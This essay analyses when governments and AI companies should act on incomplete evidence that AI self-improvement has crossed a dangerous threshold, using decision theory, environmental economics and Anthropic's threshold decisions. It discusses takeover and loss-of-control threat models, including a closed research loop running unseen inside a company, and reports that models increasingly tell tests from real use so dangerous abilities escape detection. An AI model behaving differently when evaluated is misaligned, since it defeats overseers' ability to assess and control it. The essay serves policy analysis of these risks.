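# Acting on incomplete evidence that AI has crossed a dangerous threshold

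## Thresholds, self-improvement and why proof comes late

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones, with little or no human work. For decades it was an abstract idea. As Conitzer observes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), it became plausible only once the leading AI models could program, do mathematics and research, and work coherently for long stretches. AI companies have since started to pursue it, and many of the people involved worry about where it leads. They also cannot easily tell how far along it is, so governments and companies may have to decide what to do on partial evidence, which raises the probability that AI has crossed a dangerous threshold but does not prove it.

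*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good, gave the argument its classic form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as Vernor Vinge quotes him in *Technological Singularity*. Some retellings omit this condition.

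A machine that can design a better one would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion. The outcome also depends on how much better the new machine is, how long the design takes, and whether each improvement is harder to find than the last. If each round of redesign brings half the gain of the round before, all the rounds together add up to only twice the first gain, and progress fades out. François Chollet is among the critics who expect constraints or diminishing returns of this kind, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). A September 2026 paper attempts to quantify whether automated research would speed itself up. Good also began with a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, whereas the present worry requires only a system that is good at AI research.

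### Four stages, and what would prove each

People use "AI building AI" for at least four conditions. In assistance, AI systems help human researchers. In majority automation, they do most of the tasks. In a closed loop, AI development doesn't need people for any essential step. In acceleration, the loop produces each advance faster than the one before. If this compresses years of progress into months or less, it is what "intelligence explosion" now means.

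Nobody seriously disputes that AI helps with AI research. At a July 2025 workshop described in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), staff of leading AI companies confirmed that they routinely use their own best models to build the next ones. One of them had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. It is harder to show that this help speeds up the research, and the paper cites a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Proving a speedup would require a controlled comparison. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving the same research tasks to people alone, to AI alone and to mixed teams.

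Whether AI does most of the work depends on what one counts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase in May 2026. Scribner's *What "RSI" means* (2026) reports that by September, Anthropic estimated that AI led about 26 percent of its research and development work and collaborated on 90 percent. Proving that AI does most of the work would require a fixed list of tasks, some weighting for their importance, and records of who did what. Chan and colleagues propose recording how researchers spend their time, what share of spending goes to computing power, and which actions AI systems may take without human approval.

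People still choose which problems are worth solving, and Anthropic says its models remain markedly worse than people at this. In April 2026 it reported an experiment in which a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between a poor result and the best achievable one. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent of the gap over 800 cumulative hours of work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

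The clearest proof of a closed self-improvement loop would be a successor model, better than its predecessor, that AI systems had taken from first idea to finished training with no person doing anything essential. People might still watch or approve steps. But getting this proof requires running the closed loop. Indirect evidence is available earlier. If AI-only teams match teams of people and AI across a wide range of research tasks, people no longer add much on those tasks. Testing a model by itself cannot show whether the loop is closed, because *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines closure as a property of the whole development process. The same model could be part of a closed loop at one company and an open one at another.

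Acceleration needs yet another kind of measurement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that overall speed has to be measured because it cannot be inferred from the speed of single tasks. If coding takes up half of all AI research time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole runs only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instantaneous coding would only double the overall speed, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. This is known as Amdahl's law. One usable measure of progress is the yearly reduction in the computing power developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. A single jump in that number would show a speed-up, but proving that each speed-up helps produce the next would take several rounds, each faster than the last.

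These conditions need not arrive in order. Research can speed up while people still set its direction, and the November 2026 measurement of faster research at Anthropic concerns this kind of speedup. A loop could also close and then run slowly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives two possible reasons: methods for checking results may not scale fast enough at the required quality, and factories cannot make better chips arbitrarily fast.

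### Thresholds and if-then commitments

AI companies have mostly tried to handle such dangers with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, defined in advance, that trigger stronger safeguards or other measures. Companies usually state them as if-then commitments, in which they apply measure Y if a test shows X. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, it will add stronger filters before release and guard the model's files more closely against theft. People who disagree about when X will happen can still agree on what to do if it does, since someone who thinks X is decades away gives up little by signing.

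According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated documents of this kind in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and several cover AI research itself. Google DeepMind, as quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), is concerned about models that speed up AI progress and so lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models".

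A company can word the "if" in two ways. It can promise to apply the safeguard once tests show the dangerous ability, or to apply it unless tests rule the ability out, which means showing with adequate confidence that the system has not crossed the threshold. When the tests are inconclusive, only the second wording requires the safeguard. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. If those models were in fact harmless in this respect, the safeguards were a response to a false alarm. The opposite error, a missed alarm, is failing to act when the system has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's two threshold decisions, in May 2025 and February 2026, depended on the difference between the two wordings.

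People disagree even about what counts as self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, started a project in August 2026 to work out where ordinary AI development ends and self-improvement begins. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines self-improvement as an AI system becoming able to improve its own architecture, training process or code enough to be "meaningfully more capable", and then using the improved version to make further improvements.

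The case of the employee with his thousand training environments seems to fit both parts of the definition, because an AI model made material for training its successors, and those successors can presumably make more and better material. Yet a person decided to do it, and programmers have always used software to write better software. Some observers at the 2025 workshop compared AI tools to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Whether the case counts therefore depends mostly on the word "meaningfully", which the definition doesn't quantify. The words "its own" are also unclear, and Salvaggio, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), asks what exactly the "self" is.

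Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and by that standard it wrote in mid-2026 that "we are not there yet". The Institute, using its wider definition, describes the same property as already emerging inside the leading companies. The two could agree on the facts and differ only in their definitions. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, who directs the Institute's AI security research, asks how to tell routine development from recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Asking about configurations seems right if closing the self-improvement loop depends on the tools, permissions and people around a model as much as on the model itself, but it also gives a regulator much more to inspect than a test score.

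The Institute expects small improvements to compound across models, tools and the software that coordinates them, rather than a single breakthrough. Its launch statement, *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), adds that there are no agreed signals for when to monitor more closely, coordinate a response or pause development.

### Why proof comes late

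Even with an agreed threshold, regulators might test models too late. AI companies use new models in their own research before releasing them, so the use that matters most for self-improvement begins where outsiders cannot see it. A test at public release comes after that use has begun. Toner and colleagues consider it possible that an enormous acceleration could happen secretly inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside it. A company whose lead depends on automated research also has a reason to hold its best model back for longer.

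Tests also become less useful as models improve. Scores on SWE-bench, a standard test that asks a model to fix real software bugs, rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Scores on CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce published research, rose from about 20 percent to near the maximum in fifteen months. Once a model scores 97 percent, a far more capable one can score at most three points higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to avoid this problem by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. This scale has no maximum, but it requires long tasks, and by spring 2026 METR was running short of them. METR could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours.

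A test that has become too easy for models can neither prove that a model has crossed a threshold nor rule it out. Harder tests help for a while, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. But test results also often overstate how useful a model is in practice, because real work is messier than the test.

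The companies hold the better evidence, and much of it is confidential. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases". Chan and colleagues accept that some of their proposed metrics are too sensitive to publish and suggest sharing them only with auditors or selected officials. When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic in November 2026, Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Salvaggio recounts that Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence might help other companies develop similar techniques. This problem will recur, because detailed evidence of how a company sped up its research is also, in part, a guide to doing it.

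A speed-up in AI progress is also hard to detect early. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI models can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. If both trends start from the same point, the faster one is ahead by about 16 percent after two months, a gap that one unusually good model could produce. After a year it is ahead by a factor of 2.4, which is hard to mistake for noise, but by then the faster trend has been running for a year. The trend also starts later than its cause, because an improvement takes time to increase research ability.

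More data may not end the argument even then. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect fast progress and people who expect a plateau can each fit the same evidence to their view. If models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expect a plateau see a basic limit, while those who expect fast progress see poor software tools that someone will soon fix. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, the second group sees a trend and the first sees the easy tasks going first. elsiejang1's essay *Underdetermination at the frontier* compares this to the work of the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier. He explained the odd orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. He explained Mercury's odd orbit the same way, but there was no such planet, and the fault lay in Newton's theory. He could not have known beforehand from his method which explanation would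 hold. Astronomers could safely wait for the answer, but a conclusive answer about self-improvement may come only after it is too late for any measure to prevent most of the harm.

Models acquire an ability before companies reorganize around it, so tests of research skill can give early warning as long as the tests remain informative. Toner and colleagues rank these skills from engineering, through running experiments and having ideas, to setting strategy, and suggest tracking how fast models advance through them. But they knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy, and signs of progress there might appear only shortly before full automation. Even late proof of a closed loop might come before serious harm. If systems that excel at AI research need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, before they can do much in other fields, there would be a lag in which to respond. Participants at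 the workshop disagreed about whether to expect such a lag.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may introduce, and entrench, measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends no particular policy. For automated AI research, a law that defined the danger by a SWE-bench score would have been out of date within about two years. If the law instead took effect only after a closed loop had been proven, the loop would already be running.

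David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology is easiest to control early on, when people don't know enough about its harms to justify controls. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). In his example, it would have been simple in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time everyone could see it, whole industries and cities had grown up around the car.

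Collingridge argued that technologies become harder to control as they become entrenched, because people and firms come to depend on them and defend them. Automated AI research adds another difficulty, since the technology may change faster than the rules can. But *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of experience and finds that industrial countries have managed many technological risks well. Regulators could deal with new factories because they already understood the pollutants. Civil aviation and nuclear power were manageable because they had few sites, competent operators and layers of backup. Control has been harder where the capability is diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. That describes automated AI research fairly well, although the small number of companies at the frontier makes it more like aviation. Even in the easier cases, control usually lagged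 before it caught up. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, and this counts as success only because the damage in the meantime was neither sudden nor irreversible.

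## How to weigh acting now against waiting

A late response was good enough when countries cleaned up cars. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, can help work out when that is true. Suppose a government suspects that an AI system has crossed a dangerous threshold and has one measure available, such as an order suspending certain research. Let p be the probability that the system has crossed the threshold, and L the loss if it has and nobody responds. Timely action prevents a share e of that loss but causes a loss c of its own. The table gives the total loss depending on whether the government acts in time and whether the system has crossed the threshold, with made-up numbers in brackets for L = 100, e = 0.6 and c = 5.

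| | System has crossed the threshold | System has not |
|---|---|---|
| Government acts | c + (1 − e)L (45) | False alarm: c (5) |
| Government does nothing | Missed alarm: L (100) | No cost (0) |

If the choice is now or never, acting has an expected cost of c + p(1 − e)L, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Acting is cheaper when

p > c / (eL)

With these numbers, the bar for acting is a 5/60 chance, or about 8 percent, that the alarm is real. A government just above it should act even though it expects about eleven in twelve such alarms to be false, because acting on a false alarm wastes 5, while ignoring a real one loses 55 more than acting would have.

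### Waiting for proof

Usually the government can also wait, keep testing and act once it has proof, but by then it may be too late. Let h be the chance of this if the system has crossed the threshold. It depends on how long the science takes and how long a legislature or agency takes to act on the proof, and it rises if AI research speeds up.

If the system is harmless, waiting costs nothing. If it has crossed the threshold, then with probability h the government is too late and the loss is L. With probability 1 − h the proof arrives in time, and the government pays c and still suffers the part of the loss that action can't prevent. So:

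Expected cost of waiting = p[hL + (1 − h)(c + (1 − e)L)]

Expected cost of acting now = c + p(1 − e)L

Setting the second below the first and collecting the terms in p gives the condition for acting now:

p > c / (heL + c(1 − h))

The same condition is easier to understand when written as ph(eL − c) > (1 − p)c. Acting now and waiting lead to different losses in only two situations. If the system is harmless, acting now wastes c. If it is dangerous and the window for action closes before proof arrives, acting now saves eL − c. If it is dangerous but proof arrives in time, both policies lead to the same loss.

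Evidence affects the decision by changing p, the probability that the system has crossed the threshold. Suppose the government starts with p at 10 percent, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then gets a test result that is five times as likely if the system has crossed the threshold as if it hasn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by five, to 5 to 9, so p rises to 5/14, or about 36 percent.

| Chance the window closes first (h) | Act now if p is above | Expected cost of acting now at p = 36% | Expected cost of waiting at p = 36% |
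|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 19.3 | 16.1 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 19.3 | 18.0 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 19.3 | 25.9 |
| 1 | 8% | 19.3 | 35.7 |

At 36 percent, the government should wait if h is 0.1 and act if h is 0.5 or 1, with the switch at about 0.16. Two officials could agree on what the test result means and still give opposite advice, because one thinks proof will almost certainly come in time and the other gives it a 50 percent chance. People who seem to be arguing about whether the evidence is strong enough may actually disagree about h. If h is 0.1, the government would need evidence more than eight times as likely if the AI is dangerous as if it is safe before it acted, but a ratio of 1.7 would be enough if h is 0.5.

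### What the simple model assumes

The formula assumes that proof, when it comes, is always correct, and that late action works as well as early action while the window is open. It treats the measure as all or nothing, with a cost that can't be recovered. It also assumes that acting or waiting doesn't affect what the government will learn or how long the window lasts. Finally, it assumes that the government cares only about expected cost, knows all the numbers, and decides once and alone. Relaxing these assumptions can greatly change the bar for acting.

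Reversible measures lower the bar for acting. If the government can lift its order after learning that the system is harmless, and so recover four fifths of the cost, a false alarm wastes 1 instead of 5. With h at 0.1, the bar drops from 48 to 15 percent. But the government recovers that money only if it can later rule the danger out. If tests can't do that, a measure that is reversible on paper may stay in force indefinitely, or end because people are tired of it.

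Test errors affect both the evidence available now and the value of waiting for more. The five-to-one evidence might come from a test that flags half of all systems that have crossed the threshold and a tenth of those that haven't. If a system passes that test, p falls only from 10 to about 6 percent, so a pass is weak evidence that the system hasn't crossed. Two independent flags from tests like this would raise p from 10 to 74 percent, but two tests built on the same benchmark may share a flaw, in which case the second adds little. If the awaited final test misses a fifth of dangerous systems and wrongly flags a tenth of safe ones, waiting is less useful, and the bar at h = 0.1 falls from 48 to 23 percent.

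Late action is also likely to prevent less of the loss, even inside the window. If acting after proof prevents 40 percent of the loss instead of 60 percent, the bar for acting now at h = 0.1 falls to 18 percent.

These changes all favour acting early, but other changes can raise the bar. A company that pauses alone while its rivals carry on may prevent little harm. If e is 0.1 instead of 0.6, the bar at h = 0.5 rises from 15 to 67 percent. If eL is smaller than c, the measure isn't worth taking even with proof. Acting can also cut off the evidence, since a suspended project produces no results to study, but a measure that slows development gives testers more time and so lowers h for later decisions.

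If the government can respond in stages, each step has its own threshold. Suppose it can take a first step that costs 1 and prevents 30 percent of the loss, then pay the remaining 4 for the full measure when proof arrives. With h at 0.1, it should wait if p is below about 26 percent, take the first step between 26 and 61 percent, and go straight to the full measure above that. At 36 percent, the first step is better than both of the original choices. With h at 0.5, the full measure is best from about 24 percent. Preparation, such as drafting an order before anyone needs it, can be a first step that takes very little effort.

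### The cost of repeated false alarms

An institution that acts on low probabilities will often be wrong. If a test wrongly flags one in ten harmless systems, an institution that tests ten of them has a 65 percent chance of flagging at least one. The formula includes the direct losses from each false alarm but leaves out the effect on later decisions. Companies that complied with an unnecessary order may comply more slowly next time, and legislators may take away some of the institution's powers. If this halves e, a justified order prevents only half as much harm, and the bar for acting at h = 0.5 rises from 15 to 29 percent. Lost trust can instead be counted as part of the loss from each false alarm. If it adds 5 to that loss, the bar rises to 27 percent.

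This is a reason to set a higher bar for expensive and visible measures, but not to wait for proof, because a missed alarm can also destroy trust in an institution, and it does so after the harm. It also matters whether people judge an alarm by what officials knew at the time. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis. He thinks people were right to worry about nuclear war even though it didn't happen. An agency could help protect trust in it by publishing, with each order, its estimate of the probability that the danger is real. If its estimates are accurate, about a third of the alarms it issues at 36 percent should turn out to be real. Checking this takes many alarms, however, and there may be only a few for the gravest thresholds.

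### Option value and the two kinds of irreversibility

Economists worked out the value of waiting in debates about dams and wilderness. The classic paper is Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the French economist Claude Henry published on the same effect that year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) sets out a version in which a planner chooses in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of land. Development is permanent, and the planner learns what the land will be worth in the second period only when that period starts.

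Suppose a developed valley will be worth 10 in the second period, and a wild one will be worth either 0 or 18 with equal chances. Development has the higher average value, 10 to 9. But a planner who leaves the valley alone in the first period can learn what wilderness is worth before choosing. Half the time it is worth nothing, and she develops for 10. The other half she keeps the valley wild and gets 18, so her average is 14. The extra 4, compared with developing at once, is the option value, which the OECD describes as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Developing at once makes sense only if it brings in more than 4 during the first period. Fisher shows that option value can't be negative, since a planner who learns something useless can still make the choice she would have made anyway.

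A theory of business investment contains a very similar quantity, the value of being able to postpone building a factory. Fisher argued that the two were formally equivalent. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes them. The environmental version is the value of learning if the land is preserved, while the investment version is the net value of preserving the land when learning is possible. The difference matters for AI because a delay can bring valuable information and still be a mistake, if its disadvantages outweigh the value of that information.

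Option value is sometimes used to argue for caution about new technology and sometimes to argue against early regulation. Which it supports depends on what can't be undone. It favours holding back if building or releasing a system is the permanent step, and waiting to regulate until more is known if regulation is. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, finds both kinds of permanence in environmental policy and says their effects "work in opposite directions". A power company can't get its money back for a scrubber it turns out not to need, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which leaves out the value of waiting, is biased towards adopting the policy. But greenhouse gases stay in the air and extinct species stay extinct, so the same analysis is also biased against adopting it.

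Either effect can be large. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) models a policy whose entire cost is sunk, or unrecoverable. The more uncertain the future harm, the higher the current harm must be before adoption is worthwhile. If the harm has no trend but an annual volatility of 20 percent, and the discount rate is 4 percent, the current harm must be twice what ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require. Pindyck also reports the economist Charles Kolstad's result that, if the pollution is permanent and the policy has no sunk cost, the prospect of faster learning is a reason to pollute less now. If part of the policy's cost is sunk, that prospect could be a reason to pollute either more or less. According to Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, the economic irreversibility is often larger than the environmental one.

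In the model with p and h, being able to wait accounts for the gap between the 8 percent bar and the 48 percent bar when h is only 0.1. The gap shrinks as h rises and disappears at h = 1. Weitzman makes the same point about pollution. "Wait and see" can be a sensible part of policy for ozone or sulphur dioxide, which clear quickly, because a government that sees trouble coming can still change course. But about 35 percent of any carbon dioxide that people add to the air is still there after 100 years, and about 20 percent after 1,000.

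For automated AI research, it isn't obvious whether the effects of waiting or of acting would be harder to reverse. Nobody can take back a model's files once they have spread, but a closed loop inside one company's data centres might still be easy to switch off if people notice it and keep control of the machines. A legislature can repeal a law, but it may not be able to bring back researchers who have left or regain a lead that a rival has taken. Pindyck also points out that policies are rarely "now or never" and can start small, so the choice is seldom as stark as the theory makes it.

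The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing against building superhuman AI, puts h close to 1. Its page *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* compares humanity to someone sprinting towards a cliff edge in fog. According to the page, AI development might get out of control once AI can automate all AI research, and this could happen quietly in a laboratory, with no earlier accident as a warning. It also gives the example of human brains, which are much like chimpanzee brains but about four times larger. An outside observer comparing the two would have had trouble seeing where the ability to reach the moon began. The page's conclusion is that people will have to act before they are certain. If the premise is right, waiting for proof is a bad policy. But even with h at 1, the bar in the example is 8 percent, so the argument still needs estimates of how likely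 the danger is, what the proposed measure would cost and how much harm it would prevent.

### The precautionary principle

Many environmental laws and treaties use a simpler rule, the precautionary principle, whose versions vary widely in strength. The 1992 Rio Declaration holds that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In the model, this means only that the bar is below 100 percent. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, is much stronger. It calls for precautions even where science hasn't fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, which on a strict reading sets the bar close to zero.

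*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle is "literally paralyzing" and gives no guidance. Regulating and not regulating both create risks, so a principle that forbids every step that might cause harm forbids both, along with everything in between. Requiring years of trials for a new drug, for example, protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without a treatment that works. A halt to AI research might likewise delay medical discoveries or give the lead to a less careful developer.

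Sunstein thinks people believe the precautionary principle guides them because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain of the same size, and they trust nature more than they should. They also worry about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and overlook others, such as heat waves. Some people invoke the principle out of self-interest. He notes that European farmers use it to keep out American competitors who grow genetically modified crops.

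Defenders of the precautionary principle have two good replies. The first is that the objection doesn't apply to the weak version, as Sunstein himself accepts. In *Precautions & nature* (2008) he writes that no reasonable person could object to it. The weak version is still useful because governments do wait too long, and he cites case studies in which officials reacted too slowly to real dangers, including asbestos. The second reply is that a strong principle need not cover every risk. If it applies only to irreversible catastrophes, it forbids everything only when every option threatens one. Delaying a product by six months has drawbacks, but it doesn't usually threaten an irreversible catastrophe. When both options might end in catastrophe, as people claim when they fear both runaway AI and a hostile state building advanced AI first, even the narrow principle gives no answer and one has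 to compare probabilities.

The narrow version also doesn't settle how much precaution is enough. Pindyck accepts that an unknown tipping point is a reason for earlier and stronger action, but then asks whether countries should cut their emissions to 1930 levels. An AI company that promises to apply safeguards unless tests rule a danger out takes on the Wingspread burden of proof. That promise is easy to defend when the safeguard is an extra filter, but it is much more demanding when the safeguard is a halt to research, especially if no existing test can rule the danger out.

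### Very unlikely catastrophes

If L is large enough, the formula recommends acting on almost any suspicion. Raising L from 100 to a million, with everything else unchanged, lowers the bar at h = 0.5 to about one in 60,000. Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that, for some dangers, this problem does not depend on the particular numbers chosen. Under his "dismal theorem", if probabilities shrink more slowly than losses grow as outcomes get worse, then adding ever worse outcomes to the sum makes the expected loss grow without limit.

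Such "fat tails" can come from ignorance alone. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide it is. The chance of a result five standard deviations above the average is about one in 3.5 million if the width is known, but more than one in 500 if it has to be estimated from only six past observations. More data would thin the tail, but data are scarcest for extreme events. In one of Weitzman's numerical examples, a half-percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life would justify giving up about 83 percent of consumption to avoid it.

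Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, argues that Weitzman's assumptions about how bad ruin is lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose there is a minute chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. On those assumptions, society should pay whether the chance is one in ten billion or one in a number with a million zeros. Real societies accept tiny chances of ruin when preventing them is prohibitively expensive. Nordhaus also tested how fat the tail is by estimating, from economic records of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, how quickly collapses become rarer as they become deeper. He found that they become rarer quickly enough to keep the expected loss finite, unless people are more averse to risk than economists normally observe. This is useful evidence about wars and slumps, but weaker evidence about human extinction,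 which can't appear in economic records.

Weitzman replies that the problem remains even without the infinity. If we cap the loss or cut off the tail, the recommended policy depends heavily on where we put the cap or the cut, and there's little evidence to settle that. According to Dethier, the two economists disagree more about which possibilities policymakers should consider at all than about the evidence or the theory. I find no reason in either paper to treat the choice of which possibilities to consider as a technical one.

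Weitzman asked whether his "generalized precautionary principle" would freeze all progress if taken too literally. He answered that one must judge case by case, according to how well existing knowledge limits the worst outcomes. Astronomers know a lot about asteroid orbits and past impacts, so that risk has a thin tail. His list of other possible catastrophes included "runaway computer systems", though his intuition in 2009 was that none of them was nearly as critical as climate change. By his test, automated AI research looks fat-tailed, because there are no past closed loops from which to estimate anything.

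Nordhaus also points out that the theorem contains no policies, which matters for AI too. If nothing people can do would prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes shouldn't affect the decision. In the formula, L always appears multiplied by e. Anyone who proposes a costly measure because extinction is possible therefore has to show that the measure makes extinction less likely. The measure may also have a fat tail of its own, for instance if it drives research into secret military programmes. The dispute matters less when the probability isn't tiny, because a government facing a 36 percent probability can decide without any view on one-in-a-billion events.

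### Deciding without probabilities

Rough ranges for p and h are often enough to decide whether to act, even if nobody can give exact numbers. If p is between 20 and 60 percent and h is at least 0.5, the government in the example should act, because the bar for acting is then at most 15 percent. If h might be as low as 0.1, the same range for p doesn't settle the decision, and learning more about h is probably more useful than running another capability test.

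Other rules don't require the government to estimate probabilities. The minimax rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The largest possible loss is 45 from acting and 100 from waiting, so the government acts. A related rule, minimax regret, compares how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice in hindsight. Acting needlessly gives a regret of 5 and waiting when action was needed gives a regret of 55, so the government acts under this rule too. But both rules imply probabilities. With these two options, minimax gives the same answer as being sure that the system is dangerous and that the window will close before proof arrives. Minimax regret keeps the assumption about the window but treats danger and safety as equally likely. A critic who thinks the danger is far-fetched has no reason to accept either rule.

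Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, ask what a government would need to be able to do across many futures. They note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the resulting preparations didn't allow for the symptomless spread of COVID-19. They start with four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks. For each kind, they build scenarios from every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended. They then rate each government capability by whether it would help, whether officials could use it in time, whether anything could replace it and what side effects it would have.

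A government can apply different rules to the same ratings of capabilities. A "no-regret" rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring. An insurance rule counts only the worst scenarios. In a pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, most of the rules produced nearly the same order, with the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries near the top. If this held up, governments could start preparing before they agreed on probabilities or on how much risk to accept. But the pilot is thin support, because the team did the rating itself and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. One rule, which counted only capabilities that would stop a crisis outright, also produced a different order. Mobilising institutions fell almost to the bottom, and containing AI systems already in use came first.

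The no-regret rule is most helpful with measures that few people oppose, such as better monitoring and clear emergency powers, which are useful in many futures. A long halt to research has large downsides in any future where the danger isn't real, so it can't be justified by any rule of this kind. Deciding whether to impose one still requires an estimate of p, the probability that the danger is real.

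### When many actors can decide

The discussion so far has assumed that one government decides. In practice, several companies and governments each have their own evidence and their own power to act. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, show that this can lead to harmful actions even if everyone wants what is best for all. Each actor estimates the value of a step, with random error, and takes the step if the estimate is positive. If any one of them can take the step for everybody, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which is likely to be too high. Suppose the step's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error. A single actor then takes it by mistake 16 percent of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent, and with twenty it is 97 percent.

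For emergency measures, this means that the most alarmed actor acts. Suppose five governments start with a 10 percent suspicion and run independent tests of the kind described earlier, which flag half of dangerous systems and a tenth of safe ones. If one government gets a flag, its own result raises its estimate to 36 percent. But if the other four get no flag, the combined evidence puts p at 5 percent, below both the initial 10 percent and the 8 percent bar. The lone government should then stand down, unless its evidence is better than the others'. This exception matters for AI because a company may have seen things in its own laboratory that nobody outside has.

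The curse also applies to those who want to press ahead. If five companies each judge whether a risky project is safe, the most optimistic one starts it. If a pause works only when everybody joins, any one actor can block it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld would have released if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. So the same error in judgment can produce too many emergency orders and too few joint pauses, depending on who can do what alone.

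Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position make themselves less likely to act alone by pooling their evidence, demanding a higher estimate before acting, or accepting a vote. One objection is that much progress came from people who ignored the majority. By this principle, Galileo should perhaps have obeyed the Church, and Daniel Ellsberg should have kept the Pentagon Papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may be against them, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, builds on that concession. But they argue that people remember the rebels who were right, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good. Where that deference has faded, the curse does more harm. The answer in Ellsberg's case also changes if the imagined vote includes the public as well as the officials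 who had access to the papers.

Sharing evidence and voting take time, however, and any delay raises h. In simulations by Bostrom and colleagues, a much quicker rule, letting the group's tallest member decide, did nearly as well as a majority vote. Height has nothing to do with judgment, but the rule removes the bias that comes from letting the most extreme estimate win. It gives no protection if that member judges badly. A group of governments could choose a better qualified decision-maker, but would have to do so before the alarm.

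## Anthropic's two threshold decisions, May 2025 and February 2026

Anthropic has twice had to decide whether to act without proof that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and it placed the burden of proof differently each time. In May 2025 it put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. In February 2026 it concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, although some of its tests could no longer support that conclusion.

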